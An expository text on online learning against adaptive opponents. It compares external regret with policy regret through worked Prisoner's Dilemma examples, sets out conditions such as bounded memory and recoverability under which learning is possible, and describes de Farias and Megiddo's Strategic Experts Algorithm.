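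Looking back over a year, the driver can use each day's traffic reports to work out how long another route would have taken. But suppose the airline cut its fares in January and its competitors matched the cut within a week. Given the competitors' fares on each day since then, a higher fare would have lost passengers to them. The low fare was therefore the best choice on almost every day, and the airline's external regret is close to zero. If it had kept its fares high all year, however, the competitors might have done the same, and the airline would have earned more.

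### The Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which de Farias and Megiddo use in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, is a precise example of the problem. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The learner's rewards are as follows, and the opponent's are the mirror image.

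| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. But each player earns 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. The learner has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The learner sees the opponent's move after each round and knows the rewards, so it has full information.

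Over 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, a learner that always cooperates meets 100 cooperations and earns 300. A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. External regret compares the learner's total with what the best fixed expert would have earned against the same opponent moves. Against 100 cooperations, always defecting would have earned 500, so the cooperating learner has an external regret of 200. Against one cooperation and 99 defections, always cooperating would have earned 3 and always defecting 104, so the defecting learner has an external regret of 0. Policy regret instead compares the learner's total with what the best fixed expert would have earned if Tit-for-Tat had responded to that expert's moves, which is 300 whatever the learner did.

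| Over 100 rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's reward | 300 | 104 |
| Best fixed action against the moves the opponent made | 500 | 104 |
| External regret | 200 | 0 |
| Best fixed action if the opponent responds to it | 300 | 300 |
| Policy regret | 0 | 196 |

External regret thus ranks the two learners in the wrong order. The gap also grows with the length of the game. Over $T$ rounds, the defecting learner has a policy regret of $2T-4$ and the cooperating learner has an external regret of $2T$.

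An algorithm that guarantees a small external regret must end up defecting. Cooperating earns 2 less than defecting in a round where the opponent cooperates, and 1 less in a round where the opponent defects. A learner with an external regret of at most $R$ can therefore cooperate in at most $R$ rounds. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 59 for losses between 0 and 1, or 294 on the scale of these rewards, so Hedge cooperates in at most 294 rounds on average. Tit-for-Tat cooperates only in the first round and after rounds in which the learner cooperated, so it cooperates in at most 295 rounds on average. Hedge earns at most 1 per round, plus at most 4 more in each round where Tit-for-Tat cooperates, for an expected total of at most 11,180. Always cooperating earns 30,000. A smaller regret bound would allow even less cooperation.

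Hedge goes wrong because it credits each reward to the round in which it arrives. If the learner cooperates, Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the next round, which raises that round's reward for cooperating from 0 to 3 and for defecting from 1 to 5. Cooperating therefore improves the defecting expert's record more than the cooperating expert's. De Farias and Megiddo point out that such an algorithm cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with its own, and they propose one that can, by following each expert for several rounds in a row.

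### The two definitions side by side

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the name policy regret and a notation that makes the difference easy to see. They write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$, a function of all the learner's choices up to and including the current one. The environment's reactions are already part of these functions, so it can fix them all before round 1 and still react to everything the learner does. With one fixed action $y$ as the competitor, the two regrets are

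$$\begin{aligned}
\text{external regret} &= \max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Bigr],\\
\text{policy regret} &= \max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y,y)\Bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

External regret replaces only the learner's current choice with $y$, while policy regret replaces the earlier choices too. In an oblivious environment, $f_t$ depends only on the current choice, so the two regrets are equal.

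Tit-for-Tat has a memory of one round, because the loss depends only on the learner's current and previous moves. With rewards converted to losses between 0 and 1, cooperating has a loss of 0.4 if the learner cooperated in the previous round and 1 if it defected. If the learner always defects, the loss of cooperating in every round after the first is 1 when calculating external regret and 0.4 when calculating policy regret.

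Arora, Dekel and Tewari object that external regret compares the learner with an impossible competitor, whose loss is what the learner would have suffered if the environment had reacted to $X_1,\dots,X_T$ while the learner secretly played $y$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 500 would mean defecting 100 times against an opponent that saw 100 cooperations. Against Tit-for-Tat, no sequence of moves can earn more than 302 in 100 rounds. A defection before the last round gains at most 2 immediately and loses at least 3 in the next round, so the best plan is to cooperate 99 times and then defect.

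By the same calculation, always cooperating against Tit-for-Tat falls only 2 short of the best possible sequence, so the fixed action used in policy regret is not too weak a competitor here. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter benchmark, in which the competitor may also respond to the history of the game. When two players both use Tit-for-Tat, their regret on this measure stays constant however long the game lasts, while their external regret grows in proportion to $T$.

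According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the literature had largely overlooked the problem, except for two papers, one by Merhav and colleagues (2002) and one by de Farias and Megiddo. Recent work treats policy regret as the natural measure against opponents that adapt. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for example, rejects external regret as inadequate for them.

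### Making the competitors look bad

The benchmark in external regret depends on the learner's choices, so, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari explain, a learner can reduce its external regret either by losing less or by making the competitors lose more. The benchmark in policy regret does not depend on the learner's choices, so a learner can reduce its policy regret only by losing less.

In their example, whenever the learner takes one particular action, every action has a loss of 1 in the next round. Suppose that in the first round, and after any other action, every action has a loss of 0.1. A learner that repeats the bad action for 10,000 rounds loses about 9,999. Every other action would have lost the same on that history, so the external regret is 0, but playing any other action from the start would have lost only 1,000. In their words, an algorithm of this kind is "merely learning how to make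 its competitors look bad". Always defecting against Tit-for-Tat has a similar effect, since cooperation then appears to earn 3 points over 100 rounds instead of the 300 that cooperating throughout would earn.

A learner can have small regret and a large loss without being designed to do badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an environment that runs the same calculations as Exp3 and sets each option's loss to the probability that Exp3 will pick it in that round. Exp3's probabilities approach equality, because any option it favours gets a high loss. With ten options, its expected loss is then at least 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds, while its external regret is at most about 6,786.

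A learner that picked the same option every time would do far better. The environment would still compute the probabilities that Exp3 would have after those picks, and the chosen option's probability would soon fall almost to zero, along with its loss. At the learning rate that minimises Exp3's bound for a million rounds, the learner's total loss would be about 155. This environment is designed to hurt one algorithm, whereas Tit-for-Tat is a simple, cooperative strategy that harms any learner with small external regret.

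### No learner can keep both regrets small

A learner with a small policy regret can still have a large external regret, so policy regret is not simply a stricter standard. Against Tit-for-Tat, a learner that cooperates $k$ times has an external regret of at least $k$ and earns at most $T+4(k+1)$, so its policy regret is at least $2T-4k-4$. If $k$ is small compared with $T$, the policy regret grows in proportion to $T$, and otherwise the external regret does.

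Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, state the conflict as a theorem. There are environments with bounded memory in which every sequence of choices with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and every sequence with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret. Their example has two actions, 0 and 1, and a memory of two rounds. The reward in each round is

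- 1/2 if the last two actions were both 1 and the learner plays 1 again;
- 1 if the last two actions were both 1 and the learner plays 0;
- 0 in every other case, including the first two rounds.

We call a round open if the learner played 1 in each of the previous two rounds. Let $s$ be the number of open rounds in which the learner plays 1, and $d$ the number in which it plays 0. Its total reward is $s/2+d$.

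The best competitor for external regret always plays 0. On the learner's own history it would earn 1 in every open round, or $s+d$ in total, so

$$\text{external regret} = (s+d) - \Bigl(\frac{s}{2}+d\Bigr) = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The best competitor for policy regret always plays 1. From the start of the game, that earns 1/2 in every round from the third onwards, or $T/2-1$ in total, while always playing 0 earns nothing. Hence

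$$\text{policy regret} = \frac{T}{2} - 1 - \frac{s}{2} - d.$$

Adding the two removes $s$ and leaves $T/2-1-d$. After playing 0 in an open round, the learner has to play 1 twice before another round is open. Such rounds are therefore at least three apart, and $d$ is at most $T/3$. This gives

$$\text{external regret} + \text{policy regret} \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2} - 1 - \frac{T}{3} \;=\; \frac{T}{6} - 1.$$

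At least one of the two regrets must be half of this or more, so they cannot both be sublinear. The bound holds for every sequence of actions, so randomizing does not help. The table shows four ways to play 300 rounds.

| Actions | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 repeated | 112.5 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 repeated | 100 | 0 | 49 |
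| 0 in every round | 0 | 0 | 149 |

Two of these sequences have an external regret of zero, although one earns 100 and the other earns nothing.

The theorem depends on the asymmetry between the actions. It fails for the game in the main text of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, where leaving a pair of 0s also earns 1. In that game, a learner that repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 earns 1/2 per round on average, as much as either fixed action, and its external regret is negative. The version above comes from the paper's supplement. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears in games between two learners whose strategies change slowly.

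### What external regret still guarantees

A bound on external regret still limits the learner's loss, even against an opponent that reacts. This is clearest in a constant-sum game, where the two players' losses always add up to the same number. Every such game has a value $v$, the smallest expected loss per round that the learner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that a learner with external regret $R$ over $T$ rounds has an average loss of at most $v+R/T$.

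If the opponent had drawn its moves at random with the frequencies it actually used, some fixed action of the learner would have had an expected loss of at most $v$ per round. That action would therefore have lost at most $vT$ in total on the actual moves, because its total loss depends only on how often each move occurred. The learner lost at most $R$ more than that. The proof doesn't use the order of the opponent's moves or the reasons for them, so the opponent may react to anything it has seen.

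In rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of 1 for losing, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for winning, the value of the game is 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 74, so its expected loss is at most about 0.507 per round, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and remembers every round. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) uses a guarantee of this kind to give a new proof of the min-max theorem, which says that every constant-sum game has such a value.

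Outside constant-sum games, the same argument guarantees the maximin value, the largest average reward the learner can be sure of whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1 per round, which the learner gets by always defecting. Hedge gets this much against Tit-for-Tat, but cooperating would have earned 3. Even in a constant-sum game, the learner may be able to get more than the maximin value, because, as De Farias and Megiddo note, an opponent of limited rationality may have patterns in its play that the learner could exploit.

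External regret also keeps its ordinary meaning when the environment reacts to many people but hardly at all to any one of them. Blum and Mansour describe a traffic model in which congestion depends on what all the drivers do, but each driver has a negligible effect on it. A driver can therefore judge any route by the traffic that occurred. If every driver keeps external regret small, the traffic approaches an equilibrium in which hardly any driver could save time by switching routes.

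## When is it possible at all to match the best expert?

Policy regret is the right measure of failure in a reactive environment, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every such environment. Two short constructions prove this, and in both an early mistake determines the rest of the game. Learning becomes possible if the environment lets the learner recover from its mistakes, or if the learner is compared with a weaker benchmark.

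### The secret string

De Farias and Megiddo use Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The learner loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they differ. The opponent has a secret string of $s$ heads and tails. It tosses a fair coin in each of the first $s$ rounds. If the learner's moves in those rounds match the secret string, the opponent shows tails for the rest of the game. Otherwise it keeps tossing a fair coin.

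The learner has one expert for every possible string. Each expert plays its string in the first $s$ rounds and shows heads from then on. With $s=20$ and 10,000 rounds, the expert with the right string earns 9,980 on average, because it wins every round after the twentieth. Every other expert earns 0 on average.

There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, strings of length 20. The learner's probabilities of playing them add up to 1, so it plays at least one of them with a probability of no more than one in 1,048,576. If that is the secret string, the learner's expected reward is at most $9{,}980/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.01. Its policy regret is at least

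$$\left(1-2^{-s}\right)(T-s),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$.

Seeing every expert's result would not help the learner, because the opponent's moves in the first 20 rounds are coin tosses, which carry no information about the string. If the tossing continues, the learner can later tell that it guessed wrong, but it cannot guess again. Its external regret stays close to zero, since every expert earns 0 on average against coin tosses.

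### The wrong first move

In a construction by Arora and colleagues, the learner's first action determines all its later losses. Let $y$ be the action the learner is most likely to take in round 1, and let $p$ be its probability. Every action has a loss of 0 in round 1. In each later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner started with $y$, and 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected total loss is $p(T-1)$. Any other action, played from the start, would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$. With $K$ actions, the learner's most likely first action has probability at least $1/K$, so every learner has policy regret of at least $(T-1)/K$ in some environment of this kind. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the worst-case policy regret is about 1,000 for a learner that chooses its first action uniformly at random, and 9,999 for one that always starts with the same action.

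In every round all actions have the same loss, so the external regret is zero and the learner learns nothing from full information. The learner does worse under the reverse rule, where every later round has loss 1 unless the learner began with the action it was least likely to take. Its policy regret is then at least nine tenths of 9,999.

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove the same result for Markov games, in which the players' actions also move the game between states. Here too, the opponent remembers what the learner did at the start.

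### Mistakes that cannot be undone

De Farias and Megiddo attribute the difficulty to the player having "only one chance to guess who the best expert is". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learners that act and receive rewards, call such situations traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a minimal example with two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the second to a reward of 1 forever, while in the other the rewards are swapped. The learner cannot tell which environment it is in before its first move.

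Bandit algorithms must explore, which is hard to do in environments with traps. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The environments can be familiar games. Suppose the learner plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one of two opponents and does not know which. One always cooperates, so always defecting earns 5 per round. The other plays grim trigger, cooperating until the learner first defects and then defecting forever. Against grim trigger, always cooperating earns 3 per round, while always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round.

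The two opponents behave identically until the learner defects for the first time, say in round $t$.

- Against the opponent that always cooperates, the learner has earned 3 instead of 5 in $t-1$ rounds, so its policy regret is at least $2(t-1)$.
- Against grim trigger, it earns 3 in each of the first $t-1$ rounds, 5 in round $t$, and at most 1 in each later round. This is at least $2(T-t)-2$ less than the $3T$ it would have earned by always cooperating.

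The two amounts add up to $2T-4$ for every $t$, and a learner that never defects has a regret of $2T$ against the first opponent. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner therefore has a policy regret of at least 9,998 against one of the two opponents. This also holds for a learner that randomizes when it first defects, because the sum doesn't depend on $t$.

### Environments with a short memory

One way out is to assume that the environment forgets. In Arora and colleagues' definition, an environment is $m$-memory-bounded if the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current choice and the $m$ choices before it:

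$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) = f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-m-1},x_{t-m},\dots,x_t)$$

for all choices $x$ and $x'$. After the learner has repeated an action for $m$ rounds, its loss is the same as if it had played that action from the start, so no mistake does harm for longer than $m$ rounds. An oblivious environment has $m=0$, and Tit-for-Tat has $m=1$. So does an environment that charges the learner for switching from one action to another. Grim trigger breaks the condition, as do the secret string and the wrong first move, because they react to an early choice for the rest of the game.

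The assumption meaningfully restricts the environment only if $m$ is small compared with $T$, since no environment can remember more rounds than have been played. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) summarizes earlier results showing that sublinear policy regret is possible if $m$ is sublinear in $T$ and the competitors are the fixed actions or a class only slightly larger.

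The definition counts the learner's choices, not how much the opponent has to remember. Grim trigger needs only one round of memory if it can see its own moves, because it cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and defects otherwise. After the learner's first defection, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. Liu and colleagues point out that an opponent can store information about early events in its own actions in this way, which can make sublinear regret impossible even with a memory of one round.

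They therefore assume that the opponent's memory decays exponentially. Once the last $L$ rounds are fixed, changing earlier rounds may multiply the probability of each opponent move only by a factor between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $L=10$, the probabilities can differ by about 0.05%. The condition must also hold for $L=0$, so any move the opponent might make after one history must be possible after every other. This rules out grim trigger and plain Tit-for-Tat, but versions of both that make occasional random mistakes satisfy the condition. A grim trigger that makes mistakes will eventually cooperate by accident, and if the learner cooperates in that round, the two can go on cooperating.

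A short memory removes the traps but does not always make learning feasible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider an opponent that responds by a fixed rule to the learner's current policy alone. If its responses to different policies are unrelated, the learner cannot infer anything about one policy from trying another, and the regret is at least of the order of $T$ or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. Even a Markov game with five states, five steps per episode and two actions has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora make learning feasible again by assuming that the opponent is also "consistent", meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies.

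### Flexible environments

De Farias and Megiddo restrict what the environment does in the long run instead of how far back it looks. An opponent is flexible with respect to an expert $e$ if following $e$ for long enough brings the same average reward whatever happened before. Formally, there are constants $\mu_e$, $c$ and $\tau>1/4$ such that, after every possible history,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} r_k - \mu_e\right| \le \frac{c}{s^{\tau}},$$

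where $r_1,\dots,r_s$ are the rewards in the next $s$ rounds if the learner follows $e$ in all of them.

Many flexible opponents are finite automata, which are strategies with a finite number of internal states. An automaton's state determines the probabilities of its moves, and the outcome of each round determines how the state changes. If both the expert and the opponent are automata, their pair of states forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The opponent is flexible with respect to the expert if this chain has a single recurrent class, so that it ends up circulating among the same states wherever it starts. This holds for automata of any size, though larger ones may take longer to settle.

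Both Tit-for-Tat and grim trigger are automata with two states, "cooperate next" and "defect next". If the learner always cooperates, Tit-for-Tat reaches the first state within one round. Grim trigger stays in its current state, so the learner earns 3 per round after some histories and 0 after others. Grim trigger is therefore not flexible with respect to always cooperating. It is flexible with respect to always defecting, which earns a long-run average of 1 after any history.

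Another example is an opponent with discounted memory, which keeps a score $q$ between 0 and 1. After every round it multiplies the score by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the learner cooperated, and it cooperates in the next round with probability $q$. No $m$ bounds this memory, but a move from 50 rounds ago has only about half a percent of the weight of the latest one. If the learner starts to cooperate when $q=0$, its expected reward in the round after $n$ rounds of cooperation is $3(1-0.9^n)$. Compared with 3 per round, it loses at most 30 points in total, so its average reward converges to 3.

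An environment with a bounded memory and a fixed rule is flexible with respect to every fixed action. Some papers, such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, include the fixed rule in the definition of bounded memory, but Arora and colleagues let the rule change from round to round. Suppose two experts take turns being right for stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, whatever the learner does. This environment is oblivious but not flexible, because neither expert's average reward converges.

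### Environments that allow recovery

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) directly require that mistakes be repairable. Their learner knows a possibly infinite list of environments that includes the true one, but not which one it is. It aims for the highest long-run average reward that any policy could reach.

An environment is called recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still bring the average reward as high as the best policy would have achieved from the start. Value-stability is a stronger condition that also limits how much reward is lost while recovering. Suppose player A has played $k$ rounds, perhaps badly, and then learns how the environment works, while player B has played perfectly from the start. The environment is value-stable if A's later rewards fall short of B's by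 at most an amount that is small compared with $k$, so that the loss divided by $k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows.

A row of slot machines illustrates the difference. The learner starts at machine 0, the only one that pays, and in each round it can play the current machine, move up one machine, or move down. If "down" leads straight back to machine 0, a learner that has moved up for 1,000 rounds can return in one round, and the environment is value-stable. If "down" leads back only one machine, returning takes 1,000 rounds. The learner can still reach the best average reward, so the environment is recoverable, but recovery takes as long as the detour.

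Ryabko and Hutter prove that for every list of value-stable environments there is a single policy that reaches the best long-run average in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee a policy whose average comes arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often, but the average may drop in between.

They also show that the limit on the reward lost during recovery cannot simply be dropped. In their example, action $a$ always pays 1. In environment 0, action $b$ never pays. In environment $n$, for $n\ge 1$, $b$ pays 2, but only after the learner has played $a$ at least $n$ times and has played $b$ more times in a row than it has played $a$. A learner that has played $a$ 1,000 times must therefore play $b$ 1,001 times without reward to find out whether it will pay. If the learner keeps repeating this test, its average reward in environment 0 drops to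 1/2 or less each time, while playing only $a$ would have earned 1 per round. If it stops testing, it earns at most 1 per round in some environment where it could have earned 2.

How much a mistake matters also depends on how the learner values the future. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a recoverability condition for discounted rewards, under which the loss from having followed the worst policy so far must shrink as time passes. This condition is hard to meet under geometric discounting, where each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, the next ten rounds always carry 65% of the weight of the entire future, however late it is. A ten-round recovery therefore always takes up most of the remaining weight, whereas in an undiscounted game of 10,000 rounds it takes up a thousandth of the total.

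### Environments with a small total reaction

Losses may also depend on the entire history, provided the dependence is weak. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), which introduces the algorithm COMPASS-Hedge, assumes that any expert's expected loss in round $t$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_t$ between any two histories, and that the $\varepsilon_t$ sum to at most $C\sqrt n$ over any $n$ consecutive rounds, for some constant $C$.

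For example, suppose a wrong first move adds $1/(2\sqrt t)$ to every loss in round $t$, instead of 1. The move affects every later round, but its total effect over 10,000 rounds is about 99, and the condition holds with $C=1$. Tit-for-Tat breaks the condition because the learner's previous move changes the loss of cooperating by 0.6, so the differences add up to at least 6,000 over 10,000 rounds.

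Hu and colleagues prove their bounds for external regret under full information, but the condition also controls policy regret. If an expert's total loss on the learner's history differs by at most $C\sqrt T$ from its total loss on its own history, policy regret is at most external regret plus $C\sqrt T$. With $C=1$, ten experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge therefore has policy regret of at most 207. The two regrets stay close because such an environment hardly reacts to the learner's choices. Hu and colleagues also let the cap grow as $n^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, and their regret bound then grows as $T^\gamma$ up to logarithmic factors.

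### How the conditions compare

The table applies the four conditions to the examples. "Flexible" refers to fixed actions, and "quick recovery" to value-stability.

| Environment | Bounded memory | Flexible | Quick recovery | Small total reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Opponent with discounted memory | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two experts that take turns at being right | yes | no | yes | yes |
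| Wrong first move that adds $1/(2\sqrt t)$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Grim trigger | no | no | no | no |

Quick recovery is the weakest of the four conditions because each of the other three implies it. If the memory is bounded, a learner that switches late to the best plan has, $m$ rounds after switching, the same losses as if it had followed that plan all along. If the total reaction is capped, starting late adds at most $C\sqrt n$ to the loss over the next $n$ rounds. If the environment is flexible with respect to every expert, the learner can switch to the best expert at any time and still get that expert's long-run average. The other three conditions cannot be ranked, since each holds in some row of the table where another fails.

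The weaker condition also gives a weaker guarantee. Arora and colleagues note that Ryabko and Hutter's result holds only in the limit and that their algorithm is intractable, whereas a bounded memory permits a practical algorithm with a definite rate. Being able to recover from errors is also not sufficient if the list of environments is too large. For example, when the task is to predict a sequence and any sequence is possible, past errors do no harm, but for every deterministic policy there is a sequence on which it errs in every round.

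### Lowering the benchmark

The alternative is to accept any environment and ask less of the learner. In their later paper on exploration and exploitation, de Farias and Megiddo measure each expert by its $\tau$-value. This is the largest average reward that the expert can secure from any history. More precisely, it is the least upper bound of the numbers $\mu$ for which some constant $c$ makes the expected average reward over the next $s$ rounds at least

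$$\mu - \frac{c}{s^{\tau}}$$

after every possible history and for every $s$. The exponent $\tau>0$ says how quickly the average has to get there. Flexibility requires the average to approach one number from any history, whereas the $\tau$-value is only a floor, so it exists even if the environment is not flexible.

Against Tit-for-Tat, the expert that always cooperates does worst when the learner has just defected. The expert then earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, an average of $3-3/s$ over $s$ rounds. It never earns more than 3 in a round, so its $\tau$-value is 3, with $c=3$ and $\tau=1$. The expert that always defects earns 1 per round if the learner has just defected. If the learner has just cooperated, the expert earns 5 once and then 1 per round, so its average is at most $1+4/s$ and its $\tau$-value is 1. The best expert's $\tau$-value is therefore 3 per round,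 the same as the benchmark in policy regret.

The two benchmarks differ against grim trigger. Always cooperating earns 0 forever after any history that contains a defection, so its $\tau$-value is 0, while that of always defecting is 1. A learner that always defects earns 10,004 over 10,000 rounds and meets the new benchmark, although it could have earned 30,000 by always cooperating. In the secret-string game, every expert's $\tau$-value is 0. If a wrong first move brings a loss of 1 in every later round, the benchmark is a reward of 0 per round, so even a learner punished in every round meets it.

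Ryabko and Hutter define a similar quantity, the worst-case optimal value, which is the best average that any policy can still reach after a history, minimized over all histories. The $\tau$-value benchmark reverses the order, taking each expert's worst history first and then the best expert, which can make it much lower. Suppose the learner's first move decides which of two experts earns 1 per round from then on, while the other earns 0. Each expert earns 0 after one of the possible first moves, so both $\tau$-values are 0. But after either first move, one of the experts earns 1, and the learner can find out which by trying both.

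### Is a forgiving benchmark fair?

The argument for the $\tau$-value is that no learner can do better in general. Every learner has a policy regret of at least 9,998 against at least one of two opponents, grim trigger or the one that always cooperates, so linear policy regret in such games does not distinguish good learners from bad ones. The $\tau$-value still distinguishes them when mistakes can be repaired. For example, a learner that always defects against Tit-for-Tat earns 1 per round, below the benchmark of 3, although it could have restored the higher reward at any time by cooperating.

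The $\tau$-value also does not penalize avoidable mistakes, because it judges an expert by its worst history even if that history has not occurred. A learner that has cooperated with grim trigger for 1,000 rounds is earning 3 per round, yet the benchmark is still 1, and a defection in round 1,001 would not count against the learner. The benchmark is the same for a learner with good reason to expect permanent retaliation as for one that knows nothing. It is a fair target for a guarantee that has to hold in unknown environments, but a poor measure of how much reward the learner gave up along the way.

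When a single mistake is ruinous, neither benchmark is adequate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. If a learner takes a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds, the risks add up to only 10, far below Hedge's regret bound of 107, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 22,000. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets subconstant regret as its goal, meaning that total regret, not just the average per round, goes to zero as the game gets longer.

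To reach such a goal, Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. In general this is not enough, because any algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as the game gets longer.

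## How can a learner find out an expert's long-run value?

A learner can find out an expert's long-run value only by following the expert for many rounds in a row, because the environment takes time to react. The learner does not know how many rounds are enough, because that depends on the environment. De Farias and Megiddo therefore have the learner follow an expert for longer each time it chooses that expert.

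### Why a few rounds can mislead

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat again, with one expert that always cooperates and one that always defects. A phase is a run of consecutive rounds in which the learner follows one expert. Only the first round after a switch departs from the long-run reward, with 0 instead of 3 for cooperating and 5 instead of 1 for defecting. A phase of $n$ rounds that follows a switch therefore has an average reward of

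$$\frac{3(n-1)}{n}\ \text{ for cooperating},\qquad \frac{n+4}{n}\ \text{ for defecting}.$$

| Rounds in the phase | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

Cooperating earns more when $3(n-1) > n+4$, that is, when the phase lasts at least 4 rounds. In shorter phases, the learner mostly sees how Tit-for-Tat reacted to the previous expert.

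Chang and Kaelbling (2005), in *Hedged learning*, define an expert's commitment time as the smallest number of rounds after which its average reward stays within a chosen distance of its long-run level, whatever state the opponent starts in. With the rewards above and a distance of 0.1, the commitment time against Tit-for-Tat is 30 rounds for cooperating and 40 for defecting. Chang and Kaelbling usually assume that the learner is given this number. Without it, any fixed phase length might be too short.

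### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

De Farias and Megiddo's first method, published in 2003, is the Strategic Experts Algorithm. The learner can run it without knowing the commitment time, and it uses only rewards that the learner received. For each expert $e$ it stores $n_e$, the number of phases in which the learner has followed $e$, and $M_e$, the average reward per round in those phases. Both start at 0. Phase $j$ runs as follows.

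1. With probability $1/j$, explore: pick an expert uniformly at random. Otherwise exploit: pick the expert with the highest $M_e$, breaking ties at random.
2. Increase $n_e$ by one for the chosen expert, and follow its advice for $n_e$ rounds.
3. Let $\tilde R$ be the average reward in these rounds, and replace $M_e$ with $M_e + \frac{2}{n_e+1}(\tilde R - M_e)$.

Step 2 makes the phases grow. The learner follows an expert for one round the first time it chooses that expert, two rounds the second time, and 100 rounds the hundredth time. Each expert has its own count, so an expert the learner rarely chooses still has short phases late in the game.

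The weight $2/(n_e+1)$ keeps $M_e$ equal to the plain average over all rounds spent with the expert. Write $n$ for the new value of $n_e$. The earlier phases had $1+2+\dots+(n-1) = n(n-1)/2$ rounds with average $M_e$, and the new phase adds $n$ rounds with average $\tilde R$. The average over all $n(n+1)/2$ rounds is

$$\frac{\frac{n(n-1)}{2}M_e + n\tilde R}{\frac{n(n+1)}{2}} = M_e + \frac{n}{n(n+1)/2}\bigl(\tilde R - M_e\bigr) = M_e + \frac{2}{n+1}\bigl(\tilde R - M_e\bigr).$$

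In an expert's first phase the weight is 1, so the starting value of 0 drops out.

Against Tit-for-Tat, the outcome of phase 1 matters a great deal. If the learner happens to pick the cooperating expert, it earns 3 and keeps cooperating. When it later tries defecting, it earns 5, so it defects for another phase. That phase earns 1 per round, and the learner returns to cooperating within a few phases.

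If the learner picks the defecting expert first, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. After $n$ uninterrupted phases that expert's average is $1+8/(n(n+1))$, which soon approaches 1. The learner then has to explore the cooperating expert three times before it switches. The first exploration lasts one round and earns 0. The second earns 0 and 3, which brings the average over three rounds to 1, still slightly below the defecting expert's. The third earns 0, 3 and 3, which raises the average to 1.5. From then on the learner exploits the cooperating expert, and its reward per round climbs towards 3. The learner would switch sooner only if it explored the cooperating expert twice in immediate succession.

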